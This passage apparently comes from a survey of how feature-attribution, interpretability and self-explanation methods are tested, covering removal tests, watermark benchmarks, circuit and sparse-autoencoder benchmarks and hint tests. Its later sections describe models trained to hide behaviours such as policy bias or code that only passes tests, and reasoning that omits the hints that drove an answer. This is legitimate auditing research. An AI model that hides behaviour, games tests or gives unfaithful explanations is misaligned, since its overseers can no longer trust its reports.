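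This can make a useless explanation look good. Hooker and colleagues created artificial data in which each example had 16 numbers, only four of which carried information about the answer. They then tested the worst possible explanation, which ranked the 12 useless numbers above the four useful ones. In an ordinary removal test, accuracy still fell quickly, as one would expect with a good explanation.

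Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think the case against removal tests needs a stronger argument. For a particular trained model, they say, removing the words clearly caused the drop in confidence. But people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. They imagine a model trained to label single words as positive or negative. A researcher measures a word's importance by replacing it with a blank marker and comparing the outputs. The model never saw the marker during this training, so its output for the marker depends largely on its design and on the random numbers it started from. The importance score then depends on them too, which nobody reading the explanation would expect.

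*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that large language models bring a further problem, because they may ignore the text they are given and answer from what they learned in training. If a model has learned the capital of France, it will give the right answer whichever words a researcher deletes from a passage about France, so the test cannot separate good attributions from bad ones. The model may also refuse to answer because the text looks unnatural, regardless of whether the missing words were important.

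### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a fix called ROAR, short for RemOve And Retrain. For each attribution method, they replaced the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels in every training and test image, then trained new models from scratch on the altered images. Because the new models have been trained on images with replaced pixels, a large fall in accuracy should mean that the method found the informative pixels. This worked as intended on the artificial data, where accuracy did not fall until they had removed all 12 useless numbers.

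On three collections of photographs, three attribution methods (the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and a variant called Guided Backprop) did worse than a random choice of pixels and no better than a simple edge detector, which uses no information about the model. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which measures how much those gradients vary, did far better than random. The tests took a lot of computation because they required training five models on each of 540 altered data sets.

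ROAR has its own weakness because it measures the accuracy of a retrained model, not the model being explained. Suppose a bird's head and tail each identify its species, and the original model uses only the head. An attribution that highlights the head is correct, but a model retrained on images without heads can learn to use the tail. Accuracy then hardly falls, so the attribution gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem with redundant information and suggest testing at several levels of removal to detect it.

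In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) found another reason why good methods might fail. Attribution scores can be negative. For example, a patch showing feathers may count against one species of bird because it is even better evidence for another. ROAR removes the patches with the highest scores first and leaves these negative patches in place, so the retrained model can learn to recognise the bird from them.

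Cai and colleagues keep the highest-ranked pixels, remove the rest, and retrain only the model's final layer. This is about 100 times faster than full retraining and leaves most of the original model unchanged. In this test, Integrated Gradients beat two simpler gradient methods on three small image collections. On ImageNet, it did well with ResNet-50 but hardly better than chance with the Swin transformer, a newer type of model. Cai and colleagues defend their test partly because it ranks Integrated Gradients first in the small experiments, as theory predicts. This is weak support, since researchers need such tests to check the theory. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping the highest-ranked pixels and found that it barely separated one method from another.

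The shape of the heat map can also distort ROAR scores. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, altered heat maps in ways that could not add any information about the model, and the scores often improved. Blurrier maps tended to score higher. A higher ROAR score therefore does not by itself show that a method reveals more about the model.

Hase and colleagues instead suggest preparing the model during training by adding a second copy of every text with most of its words removed at random. The model learns to handle gaps, so researchers can run removal tests on the same model that people will use. Average accuracy across six data sets fell by only 0.7 points. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of removing words and the model was trained on such removals. A bank that buys a finished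 model, unlike the model's developer, usually cannot arrange this training.

Even with prepared models, only one method consistently beat random search, which tries many random sets of words and keeps the one with the best score. Hase and colleagues designed that method to search directly for high-scoring words, and it beat the next best method by up to 17 points on comprehensiveness. Its higher scores may not mean better explanations, because a search can also find words whose removal disrupts the model without showing how it reached its answer. Cai and colleagues raise this concern about removal tests in general.

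### Filling the gaps and comparing with chance

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tests models without retraining them. It runs each test twice, once deleting words and once replacing them with other words. It also compares every explanation with random selections of the same number of words.

ICE keeps the 20% of words that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much of the model's confidence survives:

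retention = (s(kept words) − s(empty)) ÷ (s(full text) − s(empty))

Here s is the model's confidence in its answer, and s(empty) is its confidence with no text. In an example from Basu and Chakraborty, a model is 0.78 confident that a review praising a "gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" is positive, and 0.50 confident with no text. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive", its confidence is 0.72, so retention is 0.22 ÷ 0.28, or 0.79. ICE repeats the calculation for 50 random sets of words. If the explanation beats 46 of them, its win rate is 92%. Basu and Chakraborty call an explanation faithful if its win rate is above 60% and "anti-faithful" if it is below 50%.

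ICE fills the gaps with words from other texts in the same data set, excluding words that would give away the answer. In the example, this lowers retention to 0.39 and the win rate to 68%. The filled text, "gorgeous a seductive an", is still far from natural English, but this method avoids shortening the text.

ERASER published average scores for random orderings alongside its other scores, so Basu and Chakraborty are not quite fair in saying that benchmarks like it report scores without showing whether an explanation beats random words. ICE does add a win rate for each explanation and a statistical test of whether it could be due to chance.

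Basu and Chakraborty tested attention and gradient attributions on four English tasks, with 500 texts for each. Their main experiments covered seven language models with 1.5 billion to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The table gives some of the win rates for attention.

| Model and task | Words deleted | Gaps filled |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, long film reviews | 94.9% | 96.3% |
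| Qwen 2.5, whether one sentence follows from another | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.2, whether one sentence follows from another | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| GPT-2, short film reviews | 60.6% | 52.4% |
| Mistral, news topics | 51.7% | 42.7% |

For Llama 3.2 on the sentence task, the same explanations score as very faithful when the test deletes words, but worse than random when it fills the gaps. A difference this large was unusual. In 5 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the choice between deleting words and filling the gaps moved the win rate across 55%, the minimum Basu and Chakraborty count as evidence of faithfulness. They recommend using at least two ways of removing words and treating any difference between the results as uncertainty about the explanation.

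With deletion, the win rate was below 50% in 18 of the 56 English combinations of model, task and attribution method. Fourteen of the 18 used gradients, which often gave the highest scores to unimportant words at the start of a sentence. In some short film reviews, gradients gave a high score to "a" but not to the adjectives.

However, "worse than random" is too strong for some of these results. An attribution that worked no better than chance would have a win rate of about 50%, and would fall slightly below that about half the time. Nine of the 18 win rates are between 45% and 50%, and Basu and Chakraborty report margins of error as large as five or six points for other results. The other nine are between 29.5% and 44%, which is harder to explain by chance.

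Basu and Chakraborty also checked whether the explanations that did well in the test agreed more with people. On the sentence task, they measured how much the highlighted words overlapped with words that people had marked. They found no correlation between this overlap and the win rate for any of the three models they checked, with all coefficients between −0.04 and 0.04. They could have missed a weak correlation, since they only had enough data to reliably detect correlations of about 0.14 or more. Still, this is direct evidence for Jacovi and Goldberg's view that agreement with people cannot substitute for faithfulness.

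The comparison with random words matters most when any deletion lowers the model's confidence. In a further experiment, Basu and Chakraborty applied both ERASER's formulas and ICE to the written reasoning of ten larger models. They set their own pass mark for ERASER, a comprehensiveness score above 0.5. The two tests disagreed in 53 cases, and in 49 of them the explanation passed only ERASER. For one Llama model judging film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.86 but the win rate was 20%. Removing almost anything made the model less confident, so a high score was little evidence that the particular steps removed mattered.

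The result can also depend on the prompt's wording. When Basu and Chakraborty asked GPT-2 to judge short film reviews using five different prompts, the win rate for attention ranged from 43.4% to 72.7%. A bank would therefore have to repeat the test with the exact instructions its assistant uses.

### When the metrics disagree

Researchers also score explanations in many other ways. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) reviewed metrics that need no human participants. They found 362 relevant publications and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. They identified seven qualities the metrics are meant to capture, including brevity, plausibility, faithfulness and stability under small changes. They concluded that the field has no standard procedure and no agreement on which metrics to use.

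Metrics for different qualities should sometimes disagree, since a brief explanation may be less faithful than a long one, but disagreement between metrics for the same quality is more worrying. Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, using a benchmark called LATEC. They applied 17 attribution methods to models that classify photographs, medical scans and three-dimensional shapes, and scored the results with 20 metrics. They examined 7,560 combinations of method, metric, model and data set.

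The 11 faithfulness metrics often gave conflicting rankings. For images, one attention-based method came first on three metrics and 16th or 17th on three others. Integrated Gradients came fifth on insertion but 14th on deletion, although the two tests are supposed to complement each other. Klein and colleagues also checked whether the metrics for each quality agreed more closely than random rankings would. For four of the methods, the metrics did so in only about 27% of cases.

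A similar conflict appears with text. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) compared eight attribution methods on film reviews using four measures of faithfulness. The plain gradient came first on two measures and last on another, while LIME and DeepLIFT each came first on one. Dhaini and colleagues name DeepLIFT as the most faithful overall, especially on soft comprehensiveness and soft sufficiency, but in their table it comes seventh and sixth out of eight on those two measures.

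Some of these conflicts arise because the metrics test different things. Most removal tests use only the order of the scores, but a metric called infidelity also uses their size. It adds up the scores of the removed parts to predict how much the output will change, then takes the average squared error of the prediction (*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, 2026). An attribution that puts the words in the right order but exaggerates their influence could therefore do well on deletion and badly on infidelity.

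Other conflicts come from how the test works. Soft comprehensiveness, for instance, partly hides words at random according to their scores, so it can hide more of the text for one method than for another. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that this can be unfair to some methods, and adjusts for the expected loss of information.

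When metrics disagree, the choice of metrics strongly influences which method ranks best. A researcher could choose three of LATEC's metrics and present the attention-based method as the best of 17, or choose three others and present it as one of the worst. A claim that a method is "the most faithful" therefore means little unless readers know which metrics the researchers used and whether the researchers chose them before seeing the results.

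Klein and colleagues recommend ranking the methods on many metrics and publishing both the average rank and how much the ranks vary. This is better than a single score, but the average still depends on which metrics are included. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023) compared 14 metrics in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* and found that some gave very similar results. In LATEC's results for medical scans, three of the 11 faithfulness metrics ranked all 17 methods identically, so the average counts the same ranking three times.

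Agreement between metrics does not show that they are right, either. LATEC's three measures of complexity agreed almost perfectly, but rated some of the heat maps that looked simplest to Klein and colleagues as the most complex. The measures count individual pixels, regardless of whether they form one compact region.

The overall winner was Expected Gradients, which averages over several baselines. Klein and colleagues recommend starting with it because it was consistently among the best for faithfulness and stability. It ranked near the top for faithfulness on images, but on three-dimensional shapes its average rank for faithfulness put it joint eighth out of 14. LATEC did not cover language models, so a bank with a text-based assistant can't rely on its rankings.

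The bank would do better to choose a metric that suits its purpose. Comprehensiveness is more relevant if a refusal letter is supposed to include every important reason, while sufficiency is more relevant if a loan officer only needs a short extract that justifies the decision. Either way, the bank should compare the explanation's score with the score for randomly chosen words, using its own model and files.

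LATEC and most of the other studies compare attribution methods with one another, so even the top-ranked method may be unfaithful. To check faithfulness directly, researchers need a model for which they already know the correct explanation.

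## Testing explanations against a known correct answer

Researchers can test an explanation against a correct answer known in advance, called ground truth, by building the reason for the output into a model. They decide what should drive the output, train a model that has to rely on it, and check whether the explanation identifies it. They can also get ground truth by generating artificial data from a known rule, or by asking people to mark the passages they consider decisive. Each source has a weakness, and human marks have the most serious one.

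### A planted watermark

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) imagine a cancer centre that stamps the time on its X-rays and a general hospital that does not. The centre's patients are more likely to have cancer, so a model could learn to diagnose cancer from the stamp. Developers often look for such shortcuts in attribution maps, but this only works if the maps show them.

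To make the test fair, Zhou and colleagues scramble the image labels as well as adding watermarks. If they only added a watermark to every cancer image, the model might still learn the real signs of disease and ignore the watermark. In the strictest version, they relabel every image as positive or negative at random, with equal probability, then watermark all the images whose new label is positive. Nothing else in the image now predicts the label, so a model that ignores the watermark can expect to be right half the time. A model that gets 95% of a large test set right must be using the watermark.

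They then score each attribution map by how much of its weight falls on the watermark:

share = sum of |sᵢ| over the watermarked pixels ÷ sum of |sᵢ| over all pixels

Here sᵢ is the attribution score of pixel i, and the bars mean that negative scores count by their size. Suppose the absolute scores in a map add up to 40, of which 30 fall on a watermark that covers 5% of the image. The watermark's share is 30 ÷ 40, or 75%. This is far better than the 5% that randomly placed scores would average, but the right answer is close to 100%. A quarter of the weight is on pixels that could not have helped the model.

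The scored region has to include every place where a watermark might have been. If positive images have a watermark along the top edge and negative images have one along the bottom, a model can recognise a negative image by its empty top edge, and a map that highlights that edge is correct.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 models to tell apart similar species of bird, each using images with one of five planted changes, such as a watermark, a blur or a shift in colour. Seventy reached more than 95% accuracy. None of the five attribution methods consistently placed nearly all its weight in the altered region of the image. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its weight in regions that covered 40% of the image.

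A high share can be misleading too. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained models to distinguish cats from dogs. Some models learned from photographs in which 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. Others learned from photographs in which half of each had one, or none did. The models trained on the uneven watermarks clearly used them. They ranked a random dog photograph as more dog-like than a random cat photograph 92% of the time, but only 79% when the watermark was equally common on both animals.

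All five attribution methods gave the watermark far more weight than the rest of the image, regardless of which photographs the model was trained on. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in this weight, while whether the watermark had predicted the animal during training explained at most 3%. A simple edge detector produced similar maps without using the model. The methods apparently highlighted the watermark mainly because it had sharp, bright edges.

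Some of that weight may have been justified. The models trained without watermarks did slightly worse on photographs that had them, so the watermark did affect their outputs. Clark and colleagues also note that a good model may use a meaningless watermark in order to subtract it from the animal underneath. But neither point explains why the maps changed so little between models that used the watermark as evidence and models that did not. A watermark test therefore needs a control: a second model trained on images where the watermark means nothing. Zhou and colleagues similarly require the weight on uninformative features to shrink towards zero as a model becomes more accurate.

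### Randomisation checks

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed a way to check, without planting a known answer, whether a saliency map (attribution scores displayed as an image) depends on the model. The test replaces a trained model's weights with random numbers, in the whole model or in one layer at a time, and compares the maps before and after. For a model that calculates w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient explanation is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂), so new weights give a new explanation. If an image model's map hardly changes when random numbers replace everything the model learned, the map cannot help debug the model.

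In a companion check, researchers shuffle the labels in the training data, train a new model on the shuffled data, and compare its maps with the original model's. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), Adebayo and colleagues found that two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced maps that did not depend on the model's weights or training data. Both methods had done well on other metrics.

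Passing these checks proves little, since a map can change with the weights and still be wrong. Failing them may also be weaker evidence than it first seemed, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results depend on the task. Its experiments used images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, with one model trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the right object for each model and passed. When an image contains only one object, the maps from a trained model and a random one may look alike because there is nothing else to highlight.

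### Synthetic data and hand-built models

*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) describes XAI-Bench, a collection of artificial data sets with adjustable properties. It avoids SHAP's difficulty in representing a missing part of the input. Suppose a synthetic applicant's debts are known but her income is missing. Because the researchers wrote the rule that generated the applicants, they can calculate how likely each income is for someone with those debts and average the model's output accordingly. This gives the correct Shapley values, which they can compare with the estimates from SHAP and other methods. The comparison favours methods that aim at Shapley values over methods that define influence differently.

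A model can learn something other than the rule behind its training data. Zhou and colleagues describe an earlier benchmark that paired dogs and birds with particular backgrounds and treated the background as the correct explanation. They found that a model trained on these images was accurate when it saw only the background, but also when it saw only the animal. The benchmark would therefore have marked a map that highlighted the animal as wrong, even though the map could have correctly shown what the model used.

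One remedy is to design the model as well as the data. In *BEAM*, presented at a conference in August 2026, Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues (2027) construct image classifiers in which each pixel's exact contribution is known. They found that common attribution methods do not handle evidence for and against a class equally well. The methods also misrepresent non-linear relationships, highlight every copy of an object even when only some affected the output, and fail to show when a model chose a class because something was absent. This last fault would matter to the bank, because a missing payslip can be the reason for a refusal, and it leaves no words in the file for an attribution method to highlight.

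Such models are much simpler than the ones people use. *AttributionLab* (2023), another fully synthetic benchmark, acknowledges that its settings may look primitive beside real data and networks, but argues that they serve as a controlled laboratory for examining methods before deployment. That is a reasonable argument for using them to find faults, but a much weaker reason to trust a method that passes.

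### Passages marked by people

Real texts come with no known rule, so some benchmarks, such as ERASER, use answers from people. *HateXplain* (2020) was the first to do this for hate speech. Annotators labelled posts from Twitter and Gab as hateful, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words that supported their choice. According to *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), the data set has about 20,000 posts with three annotators each, who often disagreed, with agreement of 0.42 on the labels and 0.49 on the highlighted words, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Two experts who marked Portuguese comments about politicians agreed more, at 0.75 and 0.62, though they only had to choose between offensive and not offensive.

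When annotators disagree this much, the answer key depends on how researchers combine their marks. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) counts a word as correct if any annotator highlighted it. Suppose one annotator marks an insult and the word before it, another marks only the insult, and a third marks the insult and the word after it. Under this rule all three words are correct, so an explanation that highlights only the insult includes a third of the correct words. Under a majority rule, only the insult would be correct, and the same explanation would match the answer key exactly.

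As Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out, even unanimous marks show what should matter, which may not be what the model used. If a classifier flags a post because of a hashtag that often appears in hateful posts, but the annotators highlighted the insult, an explanation that correctly highlights the hashtag scores zero.

Human annotations are more useful for judging the model than for judging the explanation. If researchers already trust an attribution method, a poor match between its output and the annotations suggests that the model has learned to rely on the wrong evidence. If they do not trust the method, they cannot tell whether the model or the method is at fault.

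### Circuits and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Attribution scores show which parts of the input mattered but not what the model did with them. Researchers study that with interpretability methods, many of which look for circuits. A circuit is a set of components inside a model, and the connections between them, that performs most of the computation for one task. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares interpretability methods on the same models and tasks.

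In one task, the model has to complete a sentence such as "After Mary and John arrived, John handed the keys to" with "Mary". Other tasks involve arithmetic, simple questions about the colour of an object, and school science. Each method nominates a circuit. To test it, Mueller and colleagues overwrite everything outside the circuit with the values that the model produces for a different sentence, for example one with the names swapped. If the circuit really does the work, the model should still answer "Mary". The score is:

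faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) ÷ (m(full model) − m(empty))

Here m is how much higher the model scores the right answer than the answer that fits the other sentence. In the empty circuit, the researchers have overwritten everything. If m is 6 for the full model, −6 for the empty circuit and 3 for the nominated circuit, faithfulness is 9 ÷ 12, or 0.75.

Any method can do well by selecting nearly the whole model, so Mueller and colleagues repeat the test at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. They plot faithfulness against size and report two areas. The area under the curve is larger for methods that find the parts that help with the task. The area between the curve and 1 measures how much the circuits' behaviour differs from the full model's, and 0 is best.

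Nobody knows the true circuits in ordinary models, so these scores do not depend on a known correct answer. Mueller and colleagues therefore added a model trained to contain a known circuit. For this model, they report a score that is roughly the probability that a method ranks a connection in the circuit above one outside it. The table compares four methods with random choice on the task with names.

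| Method | Departure from GPT-2 (0 is best) | Departure from Qwen 2.5 (0 is best) | Score on the known circuit (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting each connection in turn | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Estimating that effect from one gradient | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Estimating it from several gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| Learning which connections to keep | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| Random choice | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |

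Estimating the effect from several gradients, a method related to Integrated Gradients, did best on average across the benchmark. Surprisingly, the exact method, which overwrites each connection and measures what happens, came first on GPT-2 but did worse than random choice on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues think this may be because it is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples. It also tests connections one at a time, so it can miss their combined effects. The known circuit is in a different model, so the columns are not strictly comparable. Still, a good faithfulness score on one model did not guarantee that the method would find a true circuit in another.

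A separate track tests whether methods can find where a model stores an intermediate result. Adding 17 and 25, for example, involves carrying a one. If a method has found where a model stores the carry, then copying in the value from 30 + 47, which needs no carry, should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of such swaps that have the predicted effect. The best method overall, distributed alignment search, learns from examples of what the swaps should do. Its average score for the carry was 54% on Llama 3.1 and 31% on Gemma 2. Mueller and colleagues regard the Gemma results as no better than chance and suggest that these models may not have a carry. A low score can therefore mean either that the method failed or that the model doesn't have the intermediate result. On school science questions, where the same method looked for the model's chosen answer, it averaged 88%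 on both models.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports improvements on these results from a competition using the benchmark. Combining several methods worked well for finding circuits, and methods that allow for non-linear storage made substantial gains in finding intermediate results.

### Sparse autoencoders and their benchmarks

Mueller and colleagues also tested sparse autoencoders, one of the most popular tools in the field, and found them no better than using the model's own neurons. At each step, a language model represents what it is processing as a long list of numbers, and each number usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the list as a much longer one, in which nearly all the entries are zero, and then reconstructs the original from it. Training minimises:

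squared reconstruction error + λ × sum of the entries

A larger λ increases the penalty for using many entries at once. Researchers hope each entry, called a latent, will represent one understandable concept, such as baseball or legal language.

No one has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) scores autoencoders indirectly with eight metrics. One measures whether a single latent can identify texts with a known property, such as being in French. For another, a language model writes a description of a latent and then uses the description to predict which texts will activate that latent. A third tests whether changing latents can make the model say that Paris is in Japan while it still says that Parisians speak French.

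Karvonen and colleagues tested more than 200 autoencoders of seven types. Developers had usually judged autoencoders by how accurately they reconstruct their input with few active latents, but gains on this measure did not reliably lead to gains on the other metrics. The Matryoshka design did slightly worse on this measure but was the best on five of the eight metrics.

To test the metrics themselves, researchers need autoencoders whose quality they already know. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates artificial model activity from known concepts, so researchers can measure directly how many of those concepts an autoencoder has found. One type of autoencoder improved its reconstruction without learning the true concepts, which supports the doubts about judging designs by reconstruction.

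David Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, then audited six of its metrics on real language models and, where possible, on this artificial data. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) compared 35 autoencoders trained on the artificial data with a perfect one that had the correct answers built in. One metric measures whether deleting a few latents can remove an unwanted association, such as a link between gender and profession, from a classifier. At its standard setting, it ranked the perfect autoencoder below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Another metric measures whether deleting latents damages one concept and leaves others alone. It gave lower scores the longer an autoencoder trained, at least when the test deleted 50 or more latents. Chanin recommends using neither metric.

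The other metrics were noisier than researchers had assumed. When Chanin trained four close variants of one design on a real language model, only 7 of 34 measurements reliably distinguished them, and 4 of those 7 measured only reconstruction. The best of the audited metrics was a version of the single-concept test that uses 113 data sets instead of 5.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies something like Adebayo and colleagues' idea to sparse autoencoders. It compares normal autoencoders with versions in which part of the network keeps its random starting values. When the test used five latents to detect a concept, the partly random versions scored only 3–8% lower. An autoencoder can therefore achieve much of a good score on this test with little learning.

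### When simple methods win

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares interpretability methods with much simpler alternatives on two practical tasks. The first is detecting whether a text contains a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The correct answer is known because the researchers had a language model write texts with and without the concept. The second is steering, which means changing the model's internal activity so that its answers include the concept. A language model gives each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

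The table gives average scores for 500 concepts per test on two Gemma 2 models.

| Method | Detection (1 is perfect) | Steering (2 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a model in plain words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a new method from Wu and colleagues | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
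| Sparse autoencoder, latent chosen by its existing description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, latent chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means takes the model's average internal activity on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it. This simple calculation had the highest detection score, while asking in plain words steered the model best by a wide margin. The autoencoders detected concepts poorly largely because of the descriptions, since their score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when Wu and colleagues chose latents using labelled examples. But counting words, which doesn't involve looking inside the model, scored almost the same.

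Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, offer a partial rebuttal. They chose the latents that best matched the topic tags on Stack Exchange posts. On several forums, the autoencoders steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Prompting still did better, although the researchers state in their full title that autoencoders "can outperform simple baselines". The comparison with LoRA is also generous to autoencoders, because LoRA's score comes from AxBench's original concepts. The Stack Exchange topics were probably easier, as prompting also scored higher on them. The researchers do show that AxBench underrated autoencoders by relying on poor descriptions of their latents.

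### Finding hidden behaviour

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a tool helps an investigator discover a behaviour that a model has been trained to hide. It uses versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passes the tests. The researchers trained each behaviour in two ways, using either sample conversations or invented documents that describe it. They also used two methods to train the models not to admit to the behaviour, which makes 56 models in total.

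The investigator is an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can chat with the model and, in most conditions, use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submits ten guesses, and it succeeds if another language model judges any of them correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It uses a second model to write many openings for the target model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Two similar tools also exceeded 50%. None of these tools uses the model's internals, and they all beat the tools that do. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall. Steering the model towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models reported faults they didn't have.

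A tool may score poorly because the investigator used it badly. For the model that cheats on programming problems, the autoencoder produced a good clue in the form of latents about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. Claude Haiku 4.5 is also much weaker than the best models of late 2026, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help to use a tool well. The autoencoder did help with a model that is biased against AI regulation, raising successes from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16, though the best text-continuation tool reached 15 in 16.

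### From planted cases to real models

AuditBench gives reason to doubt that results on planted cases carry over to models whose reasons nobody knows, because its results depend heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs when they used invented documents. When they used conversations and the stronger training against confession, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The best tool asks the model to continue plain text, which closely resembles the documents that some of the models had learned from. It may therefore be recovering traces of the training material, and a behaviour that developed by accident might leave no such traces.

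Sheshadri and colleagues also point out that brief training on one behaviour changes only a small, readable part of a model. Behaviour that emerges gradually throughout training may be more diffuse and harder to find. They don't know which of their models best resembles a future system with a real hidden fault, so they recommend testing tools on many kinds of model.

Chanin found that results may not even carry over between artificial cases. Across reasonable variations of the same synthetic model, the correlation between the metric for unwanted associations and an autoencoder's true quality ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. A researcher who tried only one variation could have judged the metric excellent or worthless.

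Failure on a planted case is usually better evidence than success. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso designed their artificial data to fit the assumptions behind sparse autoencoders exactly. A sparse autoencoder design that fails on this data is very unlikely to work on a real language model, where the assumptions may be false. An attribution method that misses a watermark when it was the only information the model could have used is unlikely to find a subtler shortcut. But a method that finds the watermark may just be responding to bright edges.

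Experiments on the real model can provide some of the missing evidence. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that steering tests a label causally, because if strengthening the "baseball" latent makes a model write about baseball, the label is probably not a coincidence. Steering shows what the latent can do when someone forces it to be active, but not that it caused any particular answer.

The bank can use planted cases to rule out attribution methods. It could train copies of its loan assistant to refuse applicants for several known reasons, such as a particular reference number or a missing payslip, and control copies in which these details don't affect the decision. It should reject any method that misses the planted reasons or highlights the same details in the control copies. A method that passes could still be wrong about why the assistant refused a real applicant.

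## Scoring a language model's own explanations

The bank could ask the loan assistant why it refused an applicant instead of running an attribution method. The reply would be a self-explanation, which is a language model's own account, in words, of why it gave an answer. A self-explanation can come after the answer or before it, because many models write out step-by-step reasoning, known as a chain of thought, first.

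In both cases the model produces the explanation as it produces any other text, one likely word after another. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *FaithCoT-Bench* that training mostly rewards correct answers and does little to make the written reasoning match the process behind them. A fluent explanation can therefore give a false account of how the model reached its answer.

Removal tests for attribution methods delete the parts of the input that the method ranks highest. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) note in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* that a written explanation often contains words that are not in the input. Researchers therefore can't apply removal tests directly and have had to design other tests.

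### Hint tests

A researcher first asks a model a question and records the answer. She then asks it again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint very probably influenced it, and a faithful explanation should say so. She sets aside all the other cases and calculates:

hint score = explanations that mention the hint ÷ answers that switched to the hinted one

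Suppose the bank takes 1,000 files that the assistant approved and adds a note to each saying that the branch manager expects a refusal. The assistant now refuses 200 of them, and 50 of its explanations mention the note. The hint score is 50 ÷ 200, or 25%, and 150 applicants would get a letter that omits the decisive factor. If the note had changed only 20 decisions and 5 explanations had mentioned it, the score would also be 25%, but only 15 applicants would get such a letter. The bank therefore needs to know both the score and how often the note changes a decision. It should also run the original files twice, because some decisions may change by chance, and in those cases an explanation that doesn't mention the note is correct.

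Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced tests of this kind in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin's team gave models reasoning tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard collection and added features that favoured one answer, such as a suggestion from a supposed expert or a pattern in where the correct answers appeared in worked examples. These features changed the models' answers but were rarely mentioned in the explanations.

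In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. They added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions from the MMLU and GPQA benchmarks. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

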